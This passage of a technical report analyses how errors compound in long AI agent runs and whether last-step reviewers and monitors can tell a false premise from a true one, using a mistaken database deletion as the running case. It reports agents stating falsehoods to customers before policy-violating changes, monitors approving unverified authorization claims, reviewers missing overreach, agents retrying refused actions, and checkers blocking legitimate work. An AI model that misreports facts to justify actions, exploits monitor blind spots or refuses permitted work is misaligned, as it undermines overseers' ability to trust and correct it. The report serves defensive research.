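The reviewer also needs access to the evidence. Anthropic's original reviewer for Claude Code didn't see tool results, and in the orders_2 run those results include the only document that contradicts the agent. Showing tool results to a reviewer would help it catch honest mistakes but would also expose it to any instructions planted in those results.

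In the 27 Villanova runs without contrary evidence, a reviewer might still have noticed that an invented fact had no source. A false belief taken from an out-of-date file would be harder to catch, because it would have a source and could be disproved only by querying the database.

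## Whether early errors grow or get corrected as a run lengthens

The orders_2 agent had thirty-seven steps to discover its mistake. A longer run gives an agent more chances both to notice a false premise and to adopt another. Whether errors accumulate depends heavily on how often the agent corrects them.

### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose each step has a 1% chance of adding a false premise and the agent never corrects one. A 50-step run then has a 39.5% chance ($1 - 0.99^{50}$) of ending with at least one false premise.

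Now let $e$ be the chance that an agent without a false premise adopts one at a given step, and $c$ the chance that an agent with one corrects it. If $q_n$ is the share of runs that hold a false premise after $n$ steps, then

$$
q_{n+1} = (1-c)\,q_n + e\,(1-q_n)
$$

If every run starts without one, this gives

$$
q_n = \frac{e}{e+c}\left[1-(1-e-c)^n\right]
$$

The table shows the result when $e$ is 1%:

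| Steps | No correction | 1% chance of correction per step | 10% chance of correction per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 31.8% | 9.1% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 49.1% | 9.1% |

Almost every run eventually goes wrong without correction, but correction makes the share of runs in error level off at $e/(e+c)$. If $c$ is 10%, that share stays near 9% even in long runs. The correction rate also determines how often a mistake like the one about orders_2 lasts until the deletion. A false premise has a 69% chance of surviving thirty-seven steps if $c$ is 1%, but only a 2% chance if $c$ is 10%.

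The model allows only one false premise at a time, leaves out how much harm each would do, and counts a correction that comes after the deletion as a success. It also assumes that all false premises are equally easy to correct. Suppose instead that half of new false premises have a 20% chance of correction per step and the other half are never corrected. The average chance of correction is still 10%, but about 24% of 50-step runs now end with a false premise instead of 9%, because a run that picks up an uncorrectable one keeps it to the end.

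The argument that errors compound goes back at least to Ross and Bagnell's 2010 analysis of programs that learn by imitating an expert. Suppose such a program makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ per step in situations the expert would encounter. One mistake can take it into situations it never saw in training, where it may get every remaining step wrong. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of extra mistakes can therefore be as high as $T^2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at 1% and $T$ at 50, the bound is 25 mistakes, compared with 0.5 for a program that recovers immediately after each one. The bound is a worst case, so it doesn't predict how an agent that can recover will perform.

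Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that compounding also makes small improvements valuable. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and any mistake is fatal, the agent completes a task of length $H$ with probability $s$ when

$$
H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}
$$

An agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%.

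Real runs don't always decline this smoothly. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine business over a very long run. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly connected to the context filling up. They look more like the result of a few errors that had almost no chance of being corrected than of a steady loss of reliability.

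### When a model sees its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs.

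Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The researchers scored each addition separately, so a correct addition to a wrong total still counted as correct. The decline therefore came from new mistakes, not just old ones carried forward.

"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" tests why a model's accuracy falls over a long run by rewriting the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measuring its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, which the paper attributes to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. A model that sees its own mistakes becomes more likely to make new ones, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Very large models lost almost no accuracy with a long, correct history but still got worse when it contained errors.

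Self-conditioning doesn't seem to affect reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Since the leading agents now use reasoning models, this form of self-conditioning is probably less of a problem than it was.

That result is less reassuring for a mistake like the one about orders_2. Sinha and colleagues read the Qwen3 models' reasoning and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. An agent on a long task has to refer back to its earlier conclusions, because it can't reopen every file at every step. It could stop imitating its old mistakes and still act on a false conclusion in its notes.

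Telling the Gemma3 models to check their earlier answers helped at first, but the checking used up their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The same instruction hardly improved the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked better, but this task requires only the latest total from earlier turns.

Hiding part of an agent's history can backfire when the agent needs it. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine models tasks of up to 32 steps, such as keeping several account balances or applying a series of edits to a string. Shortening the visible history made success rates fall faster as tasks got longer. In a separate task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with chains of two or four links, but only 13% of the time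 with sixteen.

A constant error rate per step best fitted the overall decline in 28 of Mittal's 36 combinations of model and task. Within long runs, however, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Agents rarely recovered after a mistake, so some of this drop may come from earlier errors carried forward. The models were old or small, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and current agents would do much better on such tasks.

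### What the length of a task can and cannot reveal

Larger datasets compare agents' success on tasks of different lengths. The research organization METR measures a task's length by how long a person needs for it, and estimates the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fitted METR's data well. An agent would then have a half-life. If it completes half of one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* gives the reasoning that a task may consist of many steps, and that failing any one of them could end the attempt.

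Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, cites a new analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible curve:

$$
S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}
$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task of length $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the overall scale. If $k$ is 1, the failure rate is constant. A $k$ below 1 appears to mean that failure becomes less likely as the task goes on, and a $k$ above 1 that it becomes more likely. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, with most around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. If this reading of $k$ is right, agents become more reliable as they work.

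In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that these curves can't show that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per minute and the other half 1%, and these risks stay constant. Among attempts still going after 30 minutes, about 95% are on the easier tasks, so the average risk has fallen from 5.5% to 1.5% per minute even though no agent has become more reliable during a task. A curve like Hamilton's could even come from agents whose failure rate rises as they work, if tasks vary enough in difficulty.

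Repeating the same task gives more information, because each attempt faces the same difficulty. In Zhao's model, the chance that two attempts both succeed on a task of length $t$ equals the chance that one attempt succeeds on a task of length $2^{1/k}t$. Two successes on a ten-minute task are therefore as likely as one success on a twenty-minute task if the failure rate is constant ($k = 1$), or on a task of about fourteen minutes if $k = 2$.

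Zhao applied this to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that failure rates decline during a task. In the older data release, the estimates for all five leading models pointed to a rising rate. Results from the newer release were less clear. The result held for three of the five leading models that allowed a comparison between separate batches of runs. It held for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

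Even these estimates assume that the beginning of a long task is as hard as a short task, and Zhao's experiments contradict that. Qwen3-8B had to calculate a chain of numbers, each from the one before. In the first experiment, it got the first 24 numbers right in 697 of 800 runs when asked for 24, but in only 573 of 800 when asked for 48, although the first 24 calculations were identical. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop, of 31.5 percentage points, on the first 48 steps of a 96-step task. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b.

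So a longer task can raise the error rate from the beginning, before any mistake has spread. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task with the correct starting number, its error rate fell back to about the level of a short task. Splitting long work into shorter tasks may therefore help, but only if someone verifies the result passed from each task to the next. If the orders_2 agent had given a colleague the note "orders_2 (test)", the colleague would have started with the same mistake.

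Even so, the tasks that agents complete have quickly grown longer. According to the review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), METR attributes this mainly to better reliability and recovery from errors. That suggests newer agents have both a lower $e$ and a higher $c$, although success rates alone can't distinguish the effects of the two.

### Planting an error and following it

A more direct approach is to introduce a known error and see what happens to it. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) explain that reading a failed run can show that an error came before the failure, but not whether the run would have succeeded without it. Their example is *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which describes agents going off course because they neither checked nor revised early assumptions, such as those about the working directory.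 The description fits several incidents in this report, but a language model categorized the failures after the runs, and nobody reran the tasks with the assumptions corrected.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, compared runs with and without an early error, using simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In half of the runs, the software changed one argument of the agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value. A request for the weather in London might become one for Manchester, or an appointment might move by 180 days. The agent couldn't stop the change, but it saw the result and could repeat the call correctly.

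Across 1,085 pairs of runs by seven models, the planted error raised the share of wrong outcomes from 52.4% to 74.5%. These figures include two models on which the error had no effect, because one rarely ran its tools and the other mostly sent invalid calls. In pairs where the altered run made no invalid calls, the increase was 44.7 percentage points. The 52.4% error rate without the planted error shows how weak these older models and their software were.

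Gurram then had three language models judge the same answers, and their judgments showed an increase of only 2.5 points. The models had a description of the task but not the correct answer, so they accepted a plausible temperature for the wrong city, much as a reviewer who hasn't seen the configuration file would accept a request to delete "the test database".

An error can last longer when the agent writes it into memory. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted false statements in 144 conversations with assistants that had long-term memory. A false answer could affect later turns if the assistant stored it or if the user asked a follow-up question that assumed it was true. The researchers allowed one of these routes, both or neither, and compared the conversations that followed.

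The false statement's influence generally faded with distance, which is evidence that errors don't always grow. Its influence faded more slowly when the error had entered memory. Sometimes the assistant stopped repeating the false statement but still produced it when asked about the subject directly. This resembles the orders_2 case, in which the mistake has no visible effect until the agent returns to the database.

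Repairing the user's question removed 27.5% of the remaining error, repairing the memory removed 70.2%, and repairing both removed 98.3%. The experiment used small models in conversation, so the percentages may not apply to agents with tools. The experiments on editing an agent's history showed that a repair for such agents may also have to include files and databases.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same program. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the code, but 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier work. The files the agents had inherited were blamed for 48% of the later failures.

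Errors can shrink as well as grow when agents pass work to one another. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors in teams of agents and measured how each agent changed them. Their model, REPA, approximates an agent's response as

$$
x_{\text{out}} = M\,x_{\text{in}}
$$

where $x_{\text{in}}$ measures how far the planted error changed the agent's input, $x_{\text{out}}$ how far it changed the output, and $M$ the agent's tendency to amplify or reduce the change. For a single kind of error, $M$ is just a number. If five agents in a row each pass on 80% of a change, about a third of it remains. If each increases it by 20%, it becomes two and a half times as large.

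REPA's predictions of which setups would be most affected had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the individual agents. Giving retrieved evidence to the agent that REPA identified as the weak point raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. These results support checking at the hand-offs where errors grow.

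Whether a model corrects an error can also depend on where the error appears to come from. In another experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp summarise, researchers took wrong claims from models' reasoning and presented them word for word as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The models explicitly corrected them 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when the same claims appeared in their own reasoning. An agent may therefore be least likely to question its own conclusions.

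### How a guess hardens into a fact

Suppose an agent writes, "orders_2 is probably the test copy, but I haven't checked." A summary might shorten this to "orders_2 is the test copy", and a memory system might store "orders_2 (test)". Both versions drop the doubt that would have prompted a check, though neither adds anything false.

In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu measured what happens when the same loss affects a claim about permission. Eleven language models acted as safety monitors and decided whether to approve 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to a company dashboard. In one version, the monitor read that a planning agent had asserted that the action was authorized, with the claim marked "UNVERIFIED". In another, it read only that the action was authorized, and in a third, that the authorization was verified.

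| Monitor | Approval with the "unverified" tag | Approval without it | Approval when marked "verified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 100% | 100% |

Without the tag, these monitors treated the claim almost exactly as if someone had verified it. Several others approved most of the actions even with the tag, so removing it could make little difference. Naming the source was a poor substitute for the tag. In the same test, Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the actions when the note called the claim "requester-reported" and 16% when it called the claim "unverified". A provenance record that gives only a claim's source may therefore omit the most important information for the monitor, which is whether anyone has verified the claim.

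Ordinary processing often removes the tag that marks a claim as unverified. In Hu's tests, summarizers dropped it in 10% to 13% of their outputs, and programs that compress notes for memory dropped it in 36% to 90%. When a claim passed through both, three monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, compared with at most 5% when the tag stayed in place.

A better summarizer kept some wording about verification 98% of the time, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. Its summaries tended to state the authorization first and put "Verification not available" at the end, so the warning was no longer clearly attached to the claim. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims worked for some models but made others refuse legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing verification status as a separate field attached to each claim, but doesn't test such a system.

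*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tracks permissions over longer histories in which they can change several times. In its benchmark, EAL-Bench, one model reads a company's messages and writes a memory of who may do what. A second model, the executor, receives only this memory and decides whether to carry out a request. A hidden ledger records the real permissions.

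In one case, a buyer is allowed to order lunches and coffee from a supplier for up to $6,000. An approver later narrows the permission to lunches. Then a purchasing record, which cannot grant permission, lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The memory writer adds refreshments to the permission, and the executor places an order the company never authorized.

Cerruti and colleagues found that writers updating a structured memory one block of messages at a time created false authority for up to 45.4% of unauthorized requests. Executors acted on that false authority in 99.0% of trials. An earlier version of the paper, with five writers instead of seven, reported 50.2% and 98.6%. When the same requests were repeated with a correct memory, the executors carried out only one unauthorized action in 390 trials. Training the executors to be more obedient wouldn't have helped,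 because they were already following their instructions.

The errors came mainly from the way the writers updated the memory. These are averages over purchasing, cybersecurity and finance tasks:

| How the writer maintained the structured memory | Unauthorized requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole history once | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Updated the memory after each block of messages | 27.7% | 94.5% |
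| As above, but rebuilt it from the full history every three blocks | 4.3% | 96.0% |
| Updated after each block, with an instruction to record only permissions from authorized approvers | 13.5% | 92.2% |

Two kinds of mistake were common. Writers mistook a casual restatement of an old permission for a new grant, or they tried and failed to record a real change, which left the old permission in place. In a separate test on purchasing histories, false authority appeared for 0.5% of unauthorized requests when nobody restated a withdrawn permission, and for 17.5% when the history contained two restatements. Writers also misread the agent's own activity log. With the log in the history, they created 171 permission records that cited nothing else, compared with four when neutral notices replaced it.

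Later updates repaired only about 2% of the errors observed in the structured memory. If a false premise in an agent's notes is equally hard to remove, the 1% column in the table at the start of this section is a better guide than the 10% column.

Cerruti and colleagues tested two safeguards that rely more on ordinary software. The first, source filtering, keeps a permission only if every message it cites comes from someone entitled to grant it. This cut unauthorized actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague's message. With the second safeguard, the model only extracts changes from each new message, and a program applies them to the memory. Unauthorized actions fell from 23.4% to 9.3% and legitimate ones from 93.0% to 68.6%, mainly because the model missed some changes. A company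 using either safeguard would have to handle many valid requests by hand.

Rebuilding the memory avoids this loss, but the writer has to read up to three times as much text. In one small test, 2.5% of unauthorized requests went through when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, compared with 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. The instruction to record only authorized permissions requires less reading, but in the cybersecurity tasks it raised unauthorized actions from 10.5% to 20.4%, because the writers produced more updates that the software had to reject.

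For orders_2, a rebuild just before the deletion would make the agent read the configuration file again, and it might read it correctly. Preserving the agent's doubts wouldn't help, because it never had any. Marking its notes as unverified would block correct deletions too, as described earlier. In Hu's pipeline test, Qwen2.5-14B refused every safe request when the tag was in place.

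## Whether a check at the last step can tell a false premise from a true one

If an agent still holds a false premise when it asks to delete a database, the last-step check is the final chance to catch the mistake. Whether the check can catch it depends on the information the check receives.

### The limit on what a check can decide

Imagine two versions of the orders_2 run. In one, orders_2 is live and the agent has misread the configuration file. In the other, orders_2 really is the test copy and the agent has read the file correctly. The agent makes the same call in both, with the same role and after the same request. Let $v(w)$ be everything the check sees in situation $w$. Its decision $d$ depends only on what it sees, so

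$$
v(w_{\text{false}}) = v(w_{\text{true}}) \;\Rightarrow\; d(v(w_{\text{false}})) = d(v(w_{\text{true}}))
$$

If the two situations look the same to the check, it must either allow both deletions, which loses the customers' orders, or block both, which stops the engineer from deleting old test data.

Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, proves a general version of this argument. If a fact must be true whenever a component takes some action, the component must know that fact whenever it takes that action. A component "knows" a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation where the component has the same information. If a check approves an action without knowing the premise, there is a possible situation where the check has the same information but the premise is false. The check would approve the action there too, so it can't guarantee that the premise is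 true. Moses gives the example of a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. When it loses its connection to the bank, it has to refuse even a customer who has plenty.

Real checks don't have to be perfect, and a language model may give different answers to the same question, so the argument has to be about how often a check blocks wrong and right actions. If the check sees the same thing whether the premise is true or false, it blocks both exactly as often. A weak clue helps only a little. Suppose the check can see only whether a database has "test" in its name, and the word is missing from 60% of the wrong targets and 20% of the right ones. Blocking every deletion where the name lacks "test" stops 60% of the mistakes and 20% of the correct deletions. No other way of using that clue can produce a gap of more than 40 percentage points between those two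 rates, however capable the model is.

Pandey and colleagues proved that a monitor watching a single run can't enforce some policies without raising false alarms, even if it sees the whole run.

### What the check has to see

To catch the orders_2 mistake, a check needs information that would be different if orders_2 were the test copy. The command, the agent's role and the engineer's request would be the same in either case, but a list of the last hour's writes would include new orders only if orders_2 were the live database.

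The information must also come from a source that doesn't depend on the agent's belief. The note "orders_2 (test)" records what the agent thinks, so it would read the same if the agent were wrong. *The Agent Knew* (2026) shows how misleading an agent's own account can be. It examined 894 changes that four older models made in simulated customer service tasks. Before 26% of the 227 changes that broke the company's policy, the agent told the customer something false that made the change look permitted, such as that a booking was less than 24 hours old. It never did so before the 667 permitted changes. A check that relied on these false statements would have approved the violations that followed, but the booking system's timestamp would have exposed the false claim about the booking's age.

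A second model isn't an independent source if it reads the same material, because an out-of-date file would probably mislead both models.

A last-step check can tell a false premise from a true one only if the premise can still be tested when the agent asks to act. The check can query a running database at any time, but it can't determine whether a job succeeded last month if the system has since deleted the log.

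Finally, the check has to test the right fact. The user can help by stating the premise. In an experiment in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), users asked agents to act on a record, and a search showed whether anything else depended on it. In some versions, the user also claimed that nothing did. When the search showed one dependent item, 27 agents acted in about two thirds of the runs without the claim, but in under a third of those with it. This false claim made the agents more careful, apparently because it showed them what to look for. They were also more willing to act when the claim was true. The newest models tested never acted on a false claim. An engineer could get the same benefit by writing "delete the old test databases, which no application uses any more".

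A check may make the wrong decision even when it is given the right fact. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 300 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same task, earlier results and proposed action, but differed in one fact that made the action safe in one case and unsafe in the other. The researchers asked six models whether to allow each action. The percentage of unsafe actions a model blocked was 53 to 73 points higher than the percentage of safe actions it blocked, depending on the model. For a perfect judge, the difference would be 100 points.

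The models missed unsafe actions much more often than they blocked safe ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, blocked 53.3% of the unsafe actions and 0.4% of the safe ones. The kind of fact also mattered:

| The fact that changed | Difference in blocking, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Whether an explicit rule permits the action | 84 to 95 points |
| What the action would affect | 49 to 95 points |
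| Whether an authorization record covers the action | 38 to 69 points |
| Whether the destination, purpose or audience is within the agreed limits | 31 to 47 points |

Larger models might do better, and some pairs may be flawed, since two human reviewers both approved only 105 of the 120 they examined. But the results support using a separate judge, because the difference fell to between 2 and 42 points when the same models had to choose the agent's next action instead of giving a verdict.

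### A thousand deletions

Suppose agents propose 1,000 deletions like the deletion of orders_2, and 50 of them rest on a false premise. One check queries the databases, catches 90% of the false premises and raises false alarms on 2% of the other 950 deletions. The table compares it with two checks whose input is the same whether or not the premise is true. These rates are invented for illustration.

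| Check | Wrong deletions stopped, of 50 | Good deletions blocked, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees no difference and blocks 2% of requests | 1 | 19 |
| Sees no difference and blocks 90% of requests | 45 | 855 |
| Queries the databases | 45 | 19 |

The check that queries the databases lets 936 deletions run, of which five are wrong. This lowers the error rate from 5% to about 0.5%. Of the 64 deletions it blocks, 45 are wrong, so an engineer who investigates a blocked deletion usually finds a mistake.

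If mistakes were rarer, most alarms would be false, as with the monitors of coding runs. If five in every 1,000 deletions were wrong, only about one alarm in five would be correct, and engineers might start overriding the alarms.

To stop 90% of the mistakes, the check must also test the premise that is false. Suppose 20 of the 50 mistakes are about which database the engineer meant, but the check looks only at recent activity. It would stop 27 of the other 30 mistakes and almost none of those 20.

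### Which premises a check can test

An action can rest on several kinds of premise, and some are much easier to test than others at the last step.

| Premise | Example | Test just before the action | Where the test can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | No application is using orders_2 | Query recent writes and open connections | An application uses the database only once a month |
| Identity of the target | orders_2 is the test copy | Look up the name in a register that the agent can't edit | The register is missing or out of date |
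| Past events | Last night's backup succeeded | Read a log, or examine what the event left behind | Nobody recorded the event |
| The user's wishes | The engineer wants orders_2 deleted | Ask the engineer | The engineer is mistaken too |
| The agent's authority | The agent may delete without asking again | Read the grant from a record outside the agent's context | The grant is vague or too broad |

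A last-step check works best on premises about the present state, because the evidence still exists and a program can often read it. The methods for testing preconditions described earlier mostly deal with such premises.

A target's identity is harder to establish because a correct name can refer to the wrong thing. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined requests to cancel computing jobs. The command often contained only a job number, while the owner's name appeared in the result of an earlier query. Even when the user's request stated whose jobs the agent could cancel, models that saw only the request and the commands approved 60% of the wrong cancellations. When the models also saw the earlier query results, they approved 4%.

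A check can test a claim about a past event only by examining what the event left behind. For a backup, the strongest test is to restore it to a spare server and look at the data. A success entry in the log is weaker evidence, because the backup program may have copied the wrong database. If nothing remains to examine, the check can't tell whether the premise is true, so it has to refuse the action or ask someone.

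A check can't find out what a user wants by querying the database. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose files. The agent tries to delete another person's files, and the check approves the command. According to the benchmark, the user meant only their own files. When the request includes that limit, the check blocks the same command. A user can therefore get a limit enforced by stating it in advance. Otherwise the check has to ask the user, and the question should include the relevant facts. If orders_2 is live, for example, "Delete orders_2, which received 40 orders this morning?" is more useful than "Delete orders_2?"

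Authority is easy to check if the software records what the agent may do. If the permission exists only as a sentence in a conversation, as in Summer Yue's case, it is hard to check for the same reason the user's wishes are.

### The same action with two histories

*Same Action, Different Justification*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, tests the indistinguishability argument directly. It uses matched pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair end in the same irreversible action, with the same tool, target and parameters, but the action is justified in only one of them. A defence separates a pair if it allows the justified action and blocks the other. The pairs fall into five families according to what makes the action unjustified.

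Filters that look for dangerous keywords did not tell any of the pairs apart, as the argument implies. A language model that saw the user's request and the action told the pairs apart in the two families where the request itself revealed the difference, but scored zero on the other three. In one of those three, the action was justified only if a verifiable chain of steps connected it to a real request, and the model mostly made the dangerous mistake of allowing actions that had no such chain.

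Three stronger models also did badly when the difference was in the chain of steps or in how much authority one agent had passed to another. Their results varied when the user's intent was ambiguous. A more capable judge may interpret an unclear request better, but it can't recover information it never receives.

The paper's own method, Causal-Chain Authorization, gives the check trusted records of where a request came from, what authority each agent received, and whether the log is complete. The check then verifies three things:

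1. An unbroken chain of recorded steps connects the action to an authenticated request from a user.
2. The action matches what the user asked for.
3. The action stays within the authority that each agent received.

It separated all five families, with a median decision time of 0.1 milliseconds. This shows that the missing information made the difference, but not that the method would do as well in practice, because the experiment supplied the trusted records and a company would have to produce them for its own systems.

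*Same Action, Different Justification* also acknowledges that an intact chain can contain false content. Like the belief labels described earlier, the method would therefore treat an honest mistake, such as the deletion of orders_2, the same as a correct deletion.

### What automated approvers notice

Yang and colleagues ran a larger test of the permission checkers in current coding agents. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up files. The requests were harmless but often didn't state their limits, and a hidden answer key defined which objects the agent could change. The researchers recorded each proposed action and the checker's decision.

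The three checkers blocked 46%, 7% and 20% of the actions that exceeded those limits, and 37%, 10% and 31% of the authorized ones. None of the three differences was statistically significant, so there was no clear evidence that the checkers could tell authorized actions from unauthorized ones. This result fits the argument's prediction for a check with the wrong information, since 132 of the 143 actions that exceeded the limits broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool result.

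Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the missing rule to each request and gave the same actions to the same checkers. The table covers those 132 actions and 11 others that exceeded the limits.

| Checker | Wrong actions approved, original request | Wrong actions approved, rule stated | Authorized actions blocked, original request | Authorized actions blocked, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
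| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model as the checker was not an adequate replacement for the rule. With the stronger model, Codex approved 82 of 84 wrong actions instead of 77, and Qwen Code approved 26 of 35 instead of 25. Claude Code approved one of 24 instead of ten, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage of the check, which Claude Code treats as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked far more legitimate actions in another set of tasks.

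Facts about the target didn't help on their own. Across ten model settings in a common test, checkers approved 58% of the wrong actions when given only the request and the commands, and 62% when also given tool results. When they were also given the rule the agent had to follow, they approved 9% without tool results and 2% with them. The fact that a file belongs to someone else helps only if the checker is also told that the agent must leave other people's files alone.

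Codex sometimes approved an action after recognising the problem. In one run with the rules stated, it gave 76 of the 84 wrong actions a low rating for authorization. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

Stating the rules also helped the agents. When the three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the rules included, none proposed an action outside its limits. This is a strong reason to write limits down, but it is a best case, because the researchers took the rules from the answer key. An engineer who believed orders_2 was a test copy could write a clear rule that permitted its deletion. The benchmark also leaves limits unstated on purpose, so the original error rates don't measure how often checkers fail in ordinary work.

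The developers' own figures look much better. Anthropic reports that in its study of paid testers, Claude Code's reviewer blocked 89% of the plainly dangerous commands, and the block rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Codex reviewer stopped 90.3% of constructed cases in which an agent went too far.

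The difference probably comes mainly from the choice of cases. OpenAI's cases included sending data out, weakening security and making irreversible changes, which often look dangerous in the command itself. Many of Yang and colleagues' cases looked like routine maintenance, as would the deletion of orders_2. The products and their models had also changed between the studies, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Neither developer's figure separates out actions based on a factual mistake.

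Developers also have to limit false alarms, because a reviewer that interrupts too often defeats its purpose. In its original tests, Anthropic found that a quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases of overreach. A slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first stage blocks, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to the 17% mentioned earlier. OpenAI's reviewer approves 99.1% of requests. In an illustration of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. It denied seven of the other 720. If a false premise led an agent to corrupt a file inside the sandbox, the reviewer would not see that action.

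A reviewer can perform worse when given more to read. Anthropic found that including the agent's messages and tool results lowered performance on its test of overreach, perhaps partly because a longer record is harder to read. Yang and colleagues, however, found that tool results helped once the rule was explicit. A short answer to one specific question, such as when orders_2 last received an order, might therefore help more than a full transcript.

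An agent can try again after a refusal, and Claude Code involves a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. An agent working from the premise that orders_2 is disposable might propose the deletion again in a different form. A model used as a checker can also give different verdicts on the same action. In three rounds of testing, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 wrong actions. If a check had an independent 10% chance of missing the mistake each time, the deletion would have a 27% chance of getting through in three attempts. A check based on a database query would avoid this problem, because the query would return the same orders each time.

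Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the reviewer may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when the reviewer lacks context about the environment. Both conditions apply in the orders_2 case.

### What people notice

An engineer who remembers the nightly copy can tell a live orders_2 from a test copy even if the prompt is the same for both. That knowledge helps only if the engineer stops to think about the request, and people who approve many requests often don't.

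As a rough estimate, if reviewers caught mistaken deletions as often as the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught dangerous commands, they would stop about seven of the 50 in the example above, or two or three at the testers' rate for long sessions. In the same experiment, Claude Code's reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and that 62% of users have used this mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision.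 For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but can execute anything in the script.

People seem to become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes AI agents had submitted to public projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their latest tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

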